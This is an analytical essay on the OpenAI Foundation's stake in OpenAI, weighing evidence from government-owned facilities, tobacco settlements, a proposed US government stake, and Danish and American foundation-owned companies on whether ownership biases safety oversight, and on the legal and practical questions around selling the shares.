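*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared how often public and private facilities in the United States violated the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, and what happened to them when they did. Both laws apply to public and private facilities. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standards, and state agencies do much of the day-to-day enforcement.

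The air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The water data covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, and governments owned 89 percent of them. Konisky and Teodoro chose these industries because a public hospital does roughly the same work as a private one, which makes the comparison fairer than one between, say, a city incinerator and a corporate aluminum smelter. They also adjusted for each facility's size and record, the state and year, and the income and ethnic makeup of the surrounding county.

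| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Unsafe or badly treated drinking water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
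| A fine for a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement for a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules in a typical year, so a 9 percent increase is only about one percentage point. The gap in water testing and reporting is better evidence of the effect of ownership, because those failures depend on management, while unsafe water can come from a polluted river no matter who owns the utility.

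The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less. Only one of the three measures of punishment showed a clear difference. For drinking water, a gap in punishment at least as large as the one observed would occur about 18 percent of the time even if ownership made no difference. Konisky and Teodoro still take that result seriously because they had records for nearly every utility in the size range they studied. When they repeated the comparison of clean air violations across a much wider range of industries, public facilities again did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

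### Other reasons for leniency

In Konisky and Teodoro's own explanation, obeying the rules takes more political effort for a public manager than for a private one. A private company that needs a new filter can often raise its prices. The manager of a city water utility may need politicians to approve a higher charge, and politicians dislike raising water bills. This explanation doesn't require the regulator to have any money at stake.

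Punishment also works less well on public bodies. A fine takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and a regulator can rarely threaten to close the only water utility in town. The EPA could not realistically shut down the U.S. Navy for polluting. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost several rulings over whether its Tellico Dam had to comply with federal environmental laws, and Congress then exempted the dam.

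Public facilities may also have harder jobs. A public hospital may have to take patients whom private hospitals turn away, which leaves it less money for pollution controls. The county-level adjustments probably account for only part of this difference.

The regulator usually did not own the facility, which is the study's greatest weakness as a guide to the Foundation. Local governments owned 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities and 302 of the 346 public power plants, while state and federal agencies enforced the law. State governments owned 23 of the power plants and 84 of the hospitals, which is closer to the Foundation's position. Those state facilities were not clearly worse than private ones at obeying the ordinary clean air rules, and there were too few of them to say much about punishment. Although the study gives good evidence that public bodies are hard to regulate, it gives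 only weak evidence that ownership makes a regulator lenient.

The Safety and Security Committee could hesitate to order a halt that shrinks the Foundation's grant budget, just as a regulator hesitates to fine a public hospital, out of concern for the people the money would help. But unlike a fine, a halt directly prevents the dangerous release.

### Separating ownership from regulation

The standard remedy is to separate the state's role as an owner clearly from its other roles, particularly market regulation. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recommends this in the 2024 edition of its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, first adopted in 2005. The ministry that holds the shares in a national airline, for example, should not also license its competitors. The guidelines also favor putting the state's shares under one ownership body, or at least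 having one body coordinate the ministries that hold them.

The rule's main purpose is fair competition. A government that both owns an airline and regulates air travel may favor its own company over private rivals. Separating the two roles makes that harder, but it offers less protection against a government that wants an entire industry to grow and so regulates all of it leniently. The ownership body and the regulator also usually answer to the same cabinet, and ministers who want the dividends can put pressure on the regulator. How much pressure they can apply depends largely on whether they can dismiss the regulator's head or cut its budget.

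The United States is useful to check against this standard because its government has recently bought stakes in so many companies. Patterson and Mallaby discuss a count of 30 announced investments, worth $26.7 billion, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast for the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization. The departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy and a federal development bank hold these stakes. Patterson points out that no single law authorizes the portfolio and no one department is accountable for it.

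The Commerce Department has made 17 of the deals. It also controls exports of advanced computer chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. If Commerce took a stake in OpenAI, the same department would own part of the company and test its models. On this evidence, the United States falls well short of the OECD's standard.

In August 2025 the government made the largest of these investments, taking about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Mallaby describes a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's share price had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, during a broad rally in chip stocks. Lutnick's calls are fairly good evidence that officials will promote a company their government partly owns,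 but they don't show that officials will take the more serious step of relaxing a safety rule for it.

### States that earn money from cigarettes

American states regulate tobacco and also earn money from its sale, through taxes and a legal settlement. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers, and agreed to pay the states every year, forever. The NYC Comptroller's *Up in Smoke* explains that the payments depend mainly on how many cigarettes the companies shipped in the previous year, with an increase of at least 3 percent a year for inflation. The states therefore gain from higher sales much as a shareholder would, though they own no shares in the companies.

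Shipments fell 62 percent, from about 442 billion cigarettes in 1999 to about 166 billion in 2024. Over the same 25 years, the inflation rule at least doubled what the companies owe for each cigarette. In 2024 the states received $5.8 billion, the smallest amount since the payments began, according to Bloomberg's *Riskiest Tobacco Bonds Slide as a Drop in Smoking Hits Payments* (2024). That comes to about 3.5 cents per cigarette, or 70 cents for a pack of 20.

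At that rate, a policy that reduced smoking by a further 10 percent would cost the states about $580 million a year in total. New York City is entitled to about 3.4 percent of the national total, so it would lose roughly $20 million a year from a budget of more than $100 billion. It would also save some of the cost of treating smokers. By contrast, a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's share price would reduce the value of the Foundation's assets by nearly a tenth.

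Many governments wanted the money sooner and borrowed against it. A typical deal worked like this:

1. The government sold its right to future tobacco payments to a separate body that it had set up for the purpose.
2. That body sold bonds to investors and passed the cash to the government.
3. The tobacco payments went toward repaying the investors.
4. If people gave up smoking faster than expected, the investors had no claim on taxpayers, as ProPublica's *How Tobacco Bonds Work and What Can Go Wrong* explains.

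A government that sold all its future payments this way would no longer lose money when people quit smoking, because investors had taken on that risk. New York City was the first to try it, in 1999, and used most of the $686 million it raised for construction and other long-term projects. But selling an asset removes a conflict of interest only if the seller keeps no stake in it, and the city kept some of the risk because it was due to receive whatever the bondholders did not need. Its financing body has since had to promise the bondholders money that would otherwise have gone to the city.

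The bond deals assumed that smoking would decline slowly. But sales have fallen by an average of 5.4 percent a year since 2009, according to an analysis by the investment firm Invesco that Octus cites. In June 2026 Nassau County, next to New York City, became the first issuer in this market to default. According to Tobacco Reporter, the county's tobacco payment that year was $14.7 million, a third of the $44.2 million in principal and interest due on 1 June.

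These defaults and near-defaults are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments protected tobacco sales above all else. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 21 percent in 2005 to almost 12 percent by 2024, and governments contributed to the decline. In American Banker's *Tobacco Payments Dip as Smokers Quit*, an analyst at the rating agency Fitch blames cigarette taxes for an unexpectedly steep drop in consumption, by one measure 9.3 percent in a single year.

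Taxes complicate the case, however, because a higher cigarette tax can raise money immediately even as it reduces the settlement payments, so a government that cared only about its budget might still choose it. Smoking might also have fallen faster if the states had earned nothing from it. A better test would compare states that sold all their payments with states that kept them. If the income biased policy, the states that sold should have become stricter about tobacco afterward than the states that didn't.

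### The proposed government stake in OpenAI

In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the U.S. government 5 percent of the company. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman had been pitching a public stake to officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger one in June. Sanders wanted the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in shares.

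Under OpenAI's version, each leading American AI company would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) valued OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion. At the company's latest valuation, it would be worth $62.5 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares for the fund and received nothing in return, the Foundation would bear about $14 billion of the cost.

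The talks were at a very early stage in July, and an agreement would probably have needed an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. It is unclear whether the talks went any further.

OpenAI pitched a government stake after the White House had asked it in June to limit its GPT-5.6 model initially to a small group of government-approved partners, citing national security. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in its decisions about whether to limit a release. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, saw "substantial conflicts of interest" in the government being both shareholder and regulator, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). Mallaby suspects that Altman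 wanted to show investors that Washington was on OpenAI's side and would help it win contracts.

Altman argues that the public should share in the wealth AI creates. He also wrote that citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules. Some critics of the plan agree that the public should share in the wealth but would use taxes to do it.

Taxes also give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's profits. If the company eventually pays the full federal rate of 21 percent, the government will get 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. A 5 percent stake would entitle it to about 4 cents of the remaining 79, increasing its interest by only about a fifth. Even the stake's full value of $62.5 billion is little more than 1 percent of what the federal government collects in a year. The bias from a 5 percent stake would therefore probably be small, although officials would see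 the cost of a strict decision much more easily in a share price than in tax revenue.

If the government owned shares only in OpenAI, it would have a reason to treat OpenAI's rivals more harshly. Owning shares in every leading company would remove that reason but leave the government with an interest in lighter rules for all of them.

A very large public stake could also make voters less likely to hold a biased regulator to account, because they might object to a costly halt themselves. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth about $180 per American, too little to change many people's views on safety. But Sanders's office valued the fund under his bill at $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per person, and said it could pay everyone $1,000 a year.

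For the Foundation, the main danger in a government stake is that two separate checks on the company would have the same bias. The White House has shown that it can slow a release without being part of the company, whatever the Foundation's committee decides. If the government and the Foundation both owned shares, a halt would cost both money, and the government would be less likely to correct the committee when it was too lenient.

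## How have foundations that kept control of a company used it?

Foundations that own companies have mostly used their control to keep those companies independent, financially cautious and profitable. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where such foundations control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the shipping line Maersk, the brewer Carlsberg and many smaller firms. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5 percent of Danish jobs and half of the country's research and development.

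Like the OpenAI Foundation, foundations that kept control of a company are nonprofits that usually have most of their wealth in one business, but most have a different purpose. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) quotes the Hempel Foundation's charter as typical. Under that charter, the foundation's first purpose is to keep the Hempel company going, and it gives to charity from the profits once that purpose is met. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, does not require OpenAI to survive.

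### How Danish foundation ownership works

A founder, usually late in life, gives a foundation a controlling block of shares and can never take them back. The foundation's directors normally choose their own successors. They elect the company's board and typically expect a say in its strategy and choice of chief executive. The company can sell shares to outside investors, but the foundation usually keeps more than half the votes, often through a class of shares that carries extra votes.

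Foundation directors in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample earned a fixed fee averaging about $13,000 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies earned, and rarely, if ever, owned shares in the company. Their position was therefore much like that of the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

A government agency checks that the foundations obey the law and their own charters. It can replace a board after gross violations, but it cannot intervene in business decisions. Its job is to protect the founder's wishes, so it is of little use as a model for state supervision of the safety of a company's products.

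### The case for keeping control

Nobody can buy a company that a foundation controls without the foundation's consent. This blocks the takeovers that drive "amoral drift" in Hart and Zingales's theory. The directors also gain nothing personally from cutting corners. A foundation that expects to own a company for generations has reason to avoid even harms that would take decades to ruin its reputation.

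Thomsen also argues that owners who want profit may exploit customers who cannot judge what they are buying, while a nonprofit owner has less reason to. Many buyers of AI models are in that position, since they have no way to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Much of this case concerns control, which Danish foundations generally get from their shares. The OpenAI Foundation does not need its ordinary shares to appoint directors, so the Danish example supports keeping control of OpenAI more than it supports keeping a quarter of the company. The argument about long-term ownership does depend on the shares, but it covers only harms that eventually affect the company itself.

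### Survival, caution and profit

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies each year. The growth figures in the table come from an earlier study that Thomsen reviews.

| Measure | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
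| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Part of assets financed by shareholders' money instead of debt | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Average growth per year, 2000–2012 | 4.8% | 6.7% |

The survival figures overstate the benefit of foundation ownership. A founder typically sets up a foundation when the company is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young could never become foundation-owned. Starting the comparison at age 30 removes this bias, and a large gap remains. By age 60, 80 percent of the other companies had disappeared, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. But takeovers count as disappearances, and companies whose owners refuse to sell will be taken over less often.

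Foundation-owned companies borrow less, which helps them get through bad years. The evidence that they plan further ahead in other ways is weaker. The index combines nine measures, such as research spending, staff cuts and long-term debt, and the small difference between 0.48 and 0.46 comes mainly from how the companies finance themselves. On the investment part of the index, large foundation-owned companies scored slightly lower than other large companies.

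Foundation-owned companies earn about average profits. Thomsen reports that large ones in Denmark earned more on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned less than other small companies.

All such comparisons are hard to interpret because these companies are not a random group. Founders probably prefer to leave a foundation in charge of a successful company, and may choose this form of ownership because the company already takes a long view. Foreign buyers also tend to acquire the most profitable of the other Danish companies, which then drop out of comparisons based on the stock exchange. The most useful check is an unpublished study by Kuhn and Thomsen that Thomsen summarizes. It compared companies that changed to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. Foundation ownership probably strengthens companies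 less than the raw figures suggest, but it does not seem to ruin them.

Nine foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped fund the project behind the survival study, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in a 2019 *Corrigendum*. The Carlsberg Foundation is supporting newer work on the same subject. The funders had an obvious interest in a favorable answer, though this doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

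### Separate boards and the profit motive

Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 to see whether the separation between a foundation's board and its company's board matters. Companies earned 6.4 percent a year on their assets where no more than two people sat on both boards, compared with 3.8 percent where three or more did. Returns were highest when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the OpenAI company's board.

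They suggest that a separate board sees the company as an owner would and judges its managers more critically. They think this explains only part of the gap, because a profitable company can more easily afford separate boards and offices. To test whether the separation or the profits came first, they scored companies in 1998 on an index of six features, including separate boards. A high score in 1998 predicted higher profits in 2003–2008, while high profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score later, which supports their explanation. However, the effect disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time. That test could reveal little, because the boards hardly changed in those years.

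Denmark's savings banks are a cautionary example of overlapping boards. From 1988 the law let these banks become companies controlled by foundations, but required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Of 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. In 2011, after the failures and some early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research, the Danish parliament dropped the board overlap requirement.

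This is a good reason to reduce the overlap at OpenAI, but Hansmann and Thomsen measured how well a board looked after profits. One feature in their index was a charter that committed the foundation to charity in general. They expected it to raise profits because directors would see the money as a means to do good, and wrote that "in effect, such foundations have a profit motive." Critics worry about this incentive at the OpenAI Foundation. The evidence for it is thin, since a charitable purpose had no clear effect of its own once they accounted for the other features. Still, if they are right about how directors think, a more independent board could guard the endowment better without becoming any more careful about the public's safety.

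### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that controls the biotechnology company Novonesis and Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Through Novo Holdings, the foundation has 77 percent of the votes at Novo Nordisk but only about 28 percent of the capital, Asianet Newsable reported. Novo Holdings receives dividends in line with its share of the capital. Novo Nordisk's dividend for 2025 came to about 52 billion Danish kroner, and Novo Holdings received 15 billion kroner that year from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis together.

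The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* describes separate management for the foundation's grants and its business interests, but the foundation's board makes the grant decisions, elects the board of Novo Holdings and sets the overall financial strategy. Besides its philanthropic mission, the foundation has a mission to be "an engaged owner" of its two companies and earn attractive returns.

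In 2025 the foundation used its control to push for changes to Novo Nordisk's board. The company's share price had slumped, and in August a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over to revive sales of Wegovy. The board wanted to add a few members with new skills while keeping some continuity. The foundation wanted much broader changes, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, announced his departure after what Fortune (2025) called a dispute over the pace of change. He and six other directors left at a shareholders' meeting on 14 November.

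Lund's replacement, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016 and was already the foundation's chair. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings but kept the foundation's, so Novo Nordisk and the foundation that controls it have the same chair, as OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation do. He intends to lead Novo Nordisk's board for three years at most.

The foundation used its power to push for a faster commercial recovery, and BioSpace reported that it had called for more aggressive changes. Novo Nordisk (2026) reported a net profit of 102 billion kroner for 2025, 1 percent more than the year before, but investors had lowered their expectations of its future, and the foundation acted on the same concern. This fits a finding from the survival study that managers of foundation-owned companies usually stay in their jobs longer than managers elsewhere, but that this advantage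 disappears after a year of losses.

The foundation lost heavily on paper when the share price fell. Novo Holdings' assets shrank by 34 percent in 2025, from 1.06 trillion kroner to 694 billion (about $107 billion), according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd* (2026). The foundation still awarded a record 11.8 billion kroner in grants and charitable investments that year, though the loss was about 31 times that amount. Novo Holdings (2026) reported income and returns of 21 billion kroner for the year, even though it received nothing from a share buyback by Novo Nordisk. Over the past ten years, about half of its results have come from investments outside the two Novo companies.

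The Novo case suggests that the OpenAI Foundation's directors might care about the share price even though the foundation could also absorb such a loss. The Danish foundation could pay for its grants, but it still replaced most of the company's elected directors within weeks of the dispute becoming public. It may have acted out of concern for patients or for the company's long-term health as much as for its own wealth, and no safety decision was at stake.

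Novo Nordisk's market value fell in February 2026 to its lowest level since before American regulators approved Wegovy in June 2021, BioSpace reported. The company's outgoing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, will run the Lundbeck Foundation from January 2027, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). That foundation owns large stakes in the drugmaker Lundbeck and other health companies. Sørensen and Knudsen both have long experience of running a drug company. That should help them understand their foundations' businesses, but it could also lead them to see problems as the companies' managers do.

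### The Hershey Trust's attempted sale

American tax law has made foundation-controlled companies rare since 1969, but the Milton Hershey School Trust still controls the Hershey chocolate company. The trust supports a school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In July 2002 its trustees announced a plan to sell their controlling interest to make the school's money less dependent on one company.

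Hershey's share price rose 25 percent, from $62.50 to $78.30, on news of the proposed sale. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company. Local people opposed the sale, and so did Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor. He persuaded a court to block it temporarily. The trustees then abandoned the sale, and the share price fell to $65.

The attorney general argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", which allowed him to weigh the town's interests against the school's. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls his handling of the case outrageous and contrary to basic trust law. It also points out that Milton Hershey had considered selling the company more than once.

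Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. They used an event study, which compares how a share price moved after news with how it would normally have moved. They concluded that the trust's control was reducing the company's value and that keeping that control made society as a whole worse off.

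Hansmann and Thomsen object that the event study covers one incident at one company. Klick and Sitkoff's own charts show Hershey's shares outperforming both its industry and the wider market over the four years around the sale. This is compatible with their finding that shareholders lost money, because a well-run company can still be worth more to a rival that could combine the two businesses. The event study is good evidence of that loss but much weaker evidence about the effect on society, since Hershey's share price would not reflect the harm a factory closure would do to the town.

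The trust itself bore part of the $2.7 billion loss, roughly $900 million if it owned about a third of the company in 2002, as it did in 2016. It also kept the risk it had tried to reduce. In 2016 Hershey still made up more than two-thirds of its investments, according to Lincoln Daily News, and Sitkoff complained that the trust was exposing money meant for needy children to "needless risk".

### Has a foundation restrained its company at its own expense?

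Neither foundation chose to lose money for the public's benefit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation stepped in to make its company more valuable. The Hershey trustees did lose money, arguably for the benefit of the town, but only because a court and public pressure stopped them from selling the company. The company did not have to change anything it made or did.

Thomsen's review covers foundation-owned companies in 13 countries and mentions no foundation that made its company withdraw a product or leave a market to protect the public. The review is mainly about profits, so it could have missed such cases. A foundation could also stop a harmful plan without outsiders hearing of it. The two delays that Zico Kolter described in court are more direct evidence of restraint than anything in the review, although nobody has said what they cost.

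In the Danish and German research, foundations come closest to sacrificing profit in how their companies treat employees. Foundation-owned companies in Denmark tend to pay well and dismiss people less often. In Germany, Draheim and Franke found that foundation-owned companies earned a lower return on shareholders' money than similar companies, perhaps partly because they kept more staff. But employees can respond to good treatment with loyalty and better work, which most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm cannot do.

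Brewers and shipping lines are also imperfect comparisons, because their foundations' charitable work is mostly separate from what the companies sell. Thomsen mentions two British exceptions, the newspaper publisher Guardian Media Group and Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships for safety. In both, the business itself serves a social mission, as OpenAI's is supposed to. A study of what their owners did when profit conflicted with good journalism or strict inspection would be much more relevant to the OpenAI Foundation than a study of Danish companies' profits.

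## Can the OpenAI Foundation sell its shares, and why might it not?

The OpenAI Foundation could probably sell all its ordinary shares and still choose OpenAI Group's directors. Under the company's charter, a single share of Class N stock carries a majority of the votes in director elections, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). There may be only one such share. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (Donovan) reports that the charter authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and the one share above the round number is presumably the Class N share.

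The memorandum with the California Attorney General does not limit sales of ordinary shares, and the Foundation can sell them without notifying the Attorney General. The Foundation keeps its vetoes over the company's mission and major asset sales as long as it holds Class N stock, whatever else it sells.

OpenAI may have other restrictions on share sales in unpublished documents. Private companies commonly require their board's consent before an owner sells shares, or let existing owners match a buyer's offer. Donovan mentions "compliance-oriented ownership restrictions" in the charter but doesn't describe them. Bracy's claim that the Foundation can sell "at any time" may therefore be slightly too strong.

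A public offering would make selling harder at first and easier later. The banks that run an offering usually make existing owners promise not to sell for about six months. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, the Foundation may have to wait until the second half. After that, American securities rules generally let an owner that controls a company sell 1 percent of it every quarter, or the average weekly trading volume if that is larger. At 1 percent a quarter, the Foundation would need about five and a half years to sell its whole stake. It could sell faster by registering a large sale with the securities regulator.

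The Foundation also has information that other sellers don't, because its Safety and Security Committee hears about dangerous models and possible halts before the public does. Trading on such information is illegal, but the Foundation could avoid most of this problem by scheduling its sales in advance.

### Has the Foundation already sold some shares?

The Foundation had little cash when it received its stake. In 2024 the nonprofit took in $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026). At the end of 2025, shares and share rights made up practically all of its $167 billion in assets, so it had not yet raised a large sum by selling shares.

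The Foundation has since started spending. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Neither that report nor Taylor's March announcement of the spending explains where the cash came from. The Foundation could have sold shares, borrowed against them or received money from OpenAI Group. It could have raised $1 billion by selling less than 0.5 percent of its stake, so a sale could easily have gone unnoticed.

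Each of these sources of money would affect the Foundation's independence differently. Selling shares would slightly reduce its dependence on the share price. Borrowing against the shares would increase that dependence, because lenders may demand repayment when the price falls. If the company paid for the grants, its managers could threaten to stop paying.

### The duty to diversify

Nearly every US state, including California and Delaware, has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model law that requires charities to diversify their investments. A charity is exempt if its board reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, the fund would serve its purposes better undiversified. A charity that receives property must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep it.

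The Foundation's board could justify keeping its shares by arguing that OpenAI is a special circumstance. The act also requires boards to consider whether an asset has a special relationship to the charity's purposes, and few assets are more closely related to a charity's purposes than OpenAI is to the Foundation's.

The board could also argue that the act doesn't apply to the shares at all. The act exempts assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its purposes rather than as an investment. A hospital, for example, doesn't have to sell its building to diversify. This argument would fit the Class N stock very well, but it fits the ordinary shares badly because the Foundation doesn't need them for control, and OpenAI describes the stake as a link between the Foundation's resources and the company's value.

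Thirteen months is not long to hold shares that are hard to sell, so the Foundation is probably not in legal trouble yet. Its position would weaken once OpenAI's shares traded on an exchange. The act would still judge a decision by what the board knew at the time, and a board that had taken advice and recorded its reasons would be hard to challenge.

The attorneys general would normally bring such a challenge. According to Bracy, California's office has confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it is investigating OpenAI, but nothing suggests that the investigation concerns diversification. California also approved the recapitalization knowing that it would leave nearly all the charity's wealth in one company.

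### What would change if it became a private foundation?

Federal tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, despite its name. Private foundations face two rules that would transform its position:

- A private foundation must pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be about fourteen times what it promised for its first year of large grants.
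- A private foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The tax on the excess starts at 10 percent of its value and rises to 200 percent if the foundation doesn't sell.

Tax regulations measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Class N stock elects all of them. This puts the Foundation well over the second limit, even though its stake is only about 22 percent. A private foundation with this stock would probably have to give up control of OpenAI, and selling ordinary shares would not help. Critics who want the Foundation to follow private foundation rules are usually thinking of the payout requirement, but the ownership limit could end the charity's oversight altogether.

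Many charities keep their public charity status by showing that at least a third of their support over five years came from the general public or governments. Some qualify with as little as a tenth if they have other evidence of public involvement. The OpenAI nonprofit received so little support in 2024 that one large payment could change whether it qualifies.

If the Foundation relies on this test, selling shares looks like the safest way to pay for grants, because profits from the sale don't count as support and so don't change the ratio. Dividends lower the ratio because they count toward total support but not public support. A gift from one donor generally counts as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support, so a $1 billion donation from OpenAI Group could lower the ratio sharply. The rules have exceptions for unusual gifts, and there are other ways to qualify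 as a public charity.

### Do the shares protect directors from other investors?

The earlier estimates of how well the stake protects directors from removal assumed that the Foundation's own shares count in the shareholders' two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain reads the charter this way.

Fried and Reiter read the same article of the charter differently. In their account, a removal needs two-thirds of the votes held by shareholders other than the Foundation, so the number of shares the Foundation holds would make no difference.

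The table shows what fraction of the other shareholders' votes a removal would need under each reading. If all shares count, this is two-thirds divided by the fraction of the company that the Foundation doesn't own.

| Foundation's stake | If all shares count | If the Foundation's shares don't count |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | 67% |
| 22% | 85% | 67% |
| 10% | 74% | 67% |
| 5% | 70% | 67% |
| None | 67% | 67% |

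Fried and Reiter's reading is probably the right one, because it is more specific and they repeat it in their comparison of OpenAI's old and new structures. They also thank Tyler Whitmer, a coauthor of Not For Private Gain's statement, for comments on their paper, though he may not agree with them on this point.

On their reading, the Foundation's directors are less protected from removal than the higher figures suggest. Microsoft would hold about 30 percent of the votes that count, just short of the third it would need to block a removal alone. If about 95 percent of the remaining shareholders agreed, they could remove a director whom both Microsoft and the Foundation supported.

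Whichever reading is correct, this is a poor reason to keep more than $260 billion in one company. Fried and Reiter think the power to remove directors has "little bite", because the Foundation can replace a removed director with anyone it likes.

A better legal reason to keep a few shares is that Delaware lets a public benefit corporation's shareholders sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. Shareholders need 2 percent of the shares to sue if the company is private, but $2 million worth is enough if it is listed. After a public offering, the Foundation could keep this right by holding about a thousandth of 1 percent of its present stake.

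### Other reasons to hold

The most obvious reason not to sell is that the shares may keep rising in value. If the Foundation had sold half its shares at the recapitalization price, it would have missed a gain of roughly $70 billion by December 2026, less whatever it earned on the proceeds. Directors who expect AGI within a few years may think most of the growth is still to come.

Finding buyers is also hard. At OpenAI's latest valuation, 1 percent of the company is worth $12.5 billion, more than the $11 billion that OpenAI had raised in a round it was struggling to fill. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that when the company filed for a public offering in June, it had not settled the timing and saw advantages in staying private. Until OpenAI lists, the Foundation would be seeking money from many of the same investors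 as the company.

That creates another conflict for the directors who sit on both boards. As Foundation directors, they might want to sell while the price is high, but as company directors, they would not want a huge seller competing with the company's own fundraising. When they vote on the Foundation's investments, they should follow their duty to the Foundation, but this is another decision that would be easier for a separate board.

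Selling can also lower the share price, because investors might suspect that an owner with board seats knows something they don't. Suppose the Foundation sold a tenth of a $270 billion stake and this made the share price fall 5 percent. It would raise about $26 billion, but its remaining shares would lose about $12 billion in value. Investors would have less reason for suspicion if the Foundation had explained beforehand that it was selling to pay for grants and would continue at a steady rate. If the price collapsed anyway, the stake was probably never worth what the valuation implied.

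Some of the resistance to selling may come from attachment. Foundations often keep the shares that made them rich because their directors know and admire the company, though several large ones have sold. The attachment is probably unusually strong at OpenAI, where the charity founded the company and the company's chief executive sits on the charity's board.

Another argument for keeping the shares is that they will be worth most when the Foundation most needs money. If AI advances quickly, OpenAI will probably prosper, and society will need more help with lost jobs and new dangers. That would be a good reason for a charity with no say over OpenAI to keep the shares. But the argument fails in the case that matters most for safety, because a disaster caused by OpenAI's own model would destroy the endowment when the victims needed it.

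### Would investors trust an overseer without shares?

Investors might prefer an overseer that loses money when they do. Fried and Reiter give the example of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the company's social mission. In 2021, over Unilever's objections, those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the partner what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

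Fried and Reiter conclude that overseers who answer to nobody can harm both investors and their own mission. They doubt that directors accountable to people with money at risk would have caused either this dispute or the attempted dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

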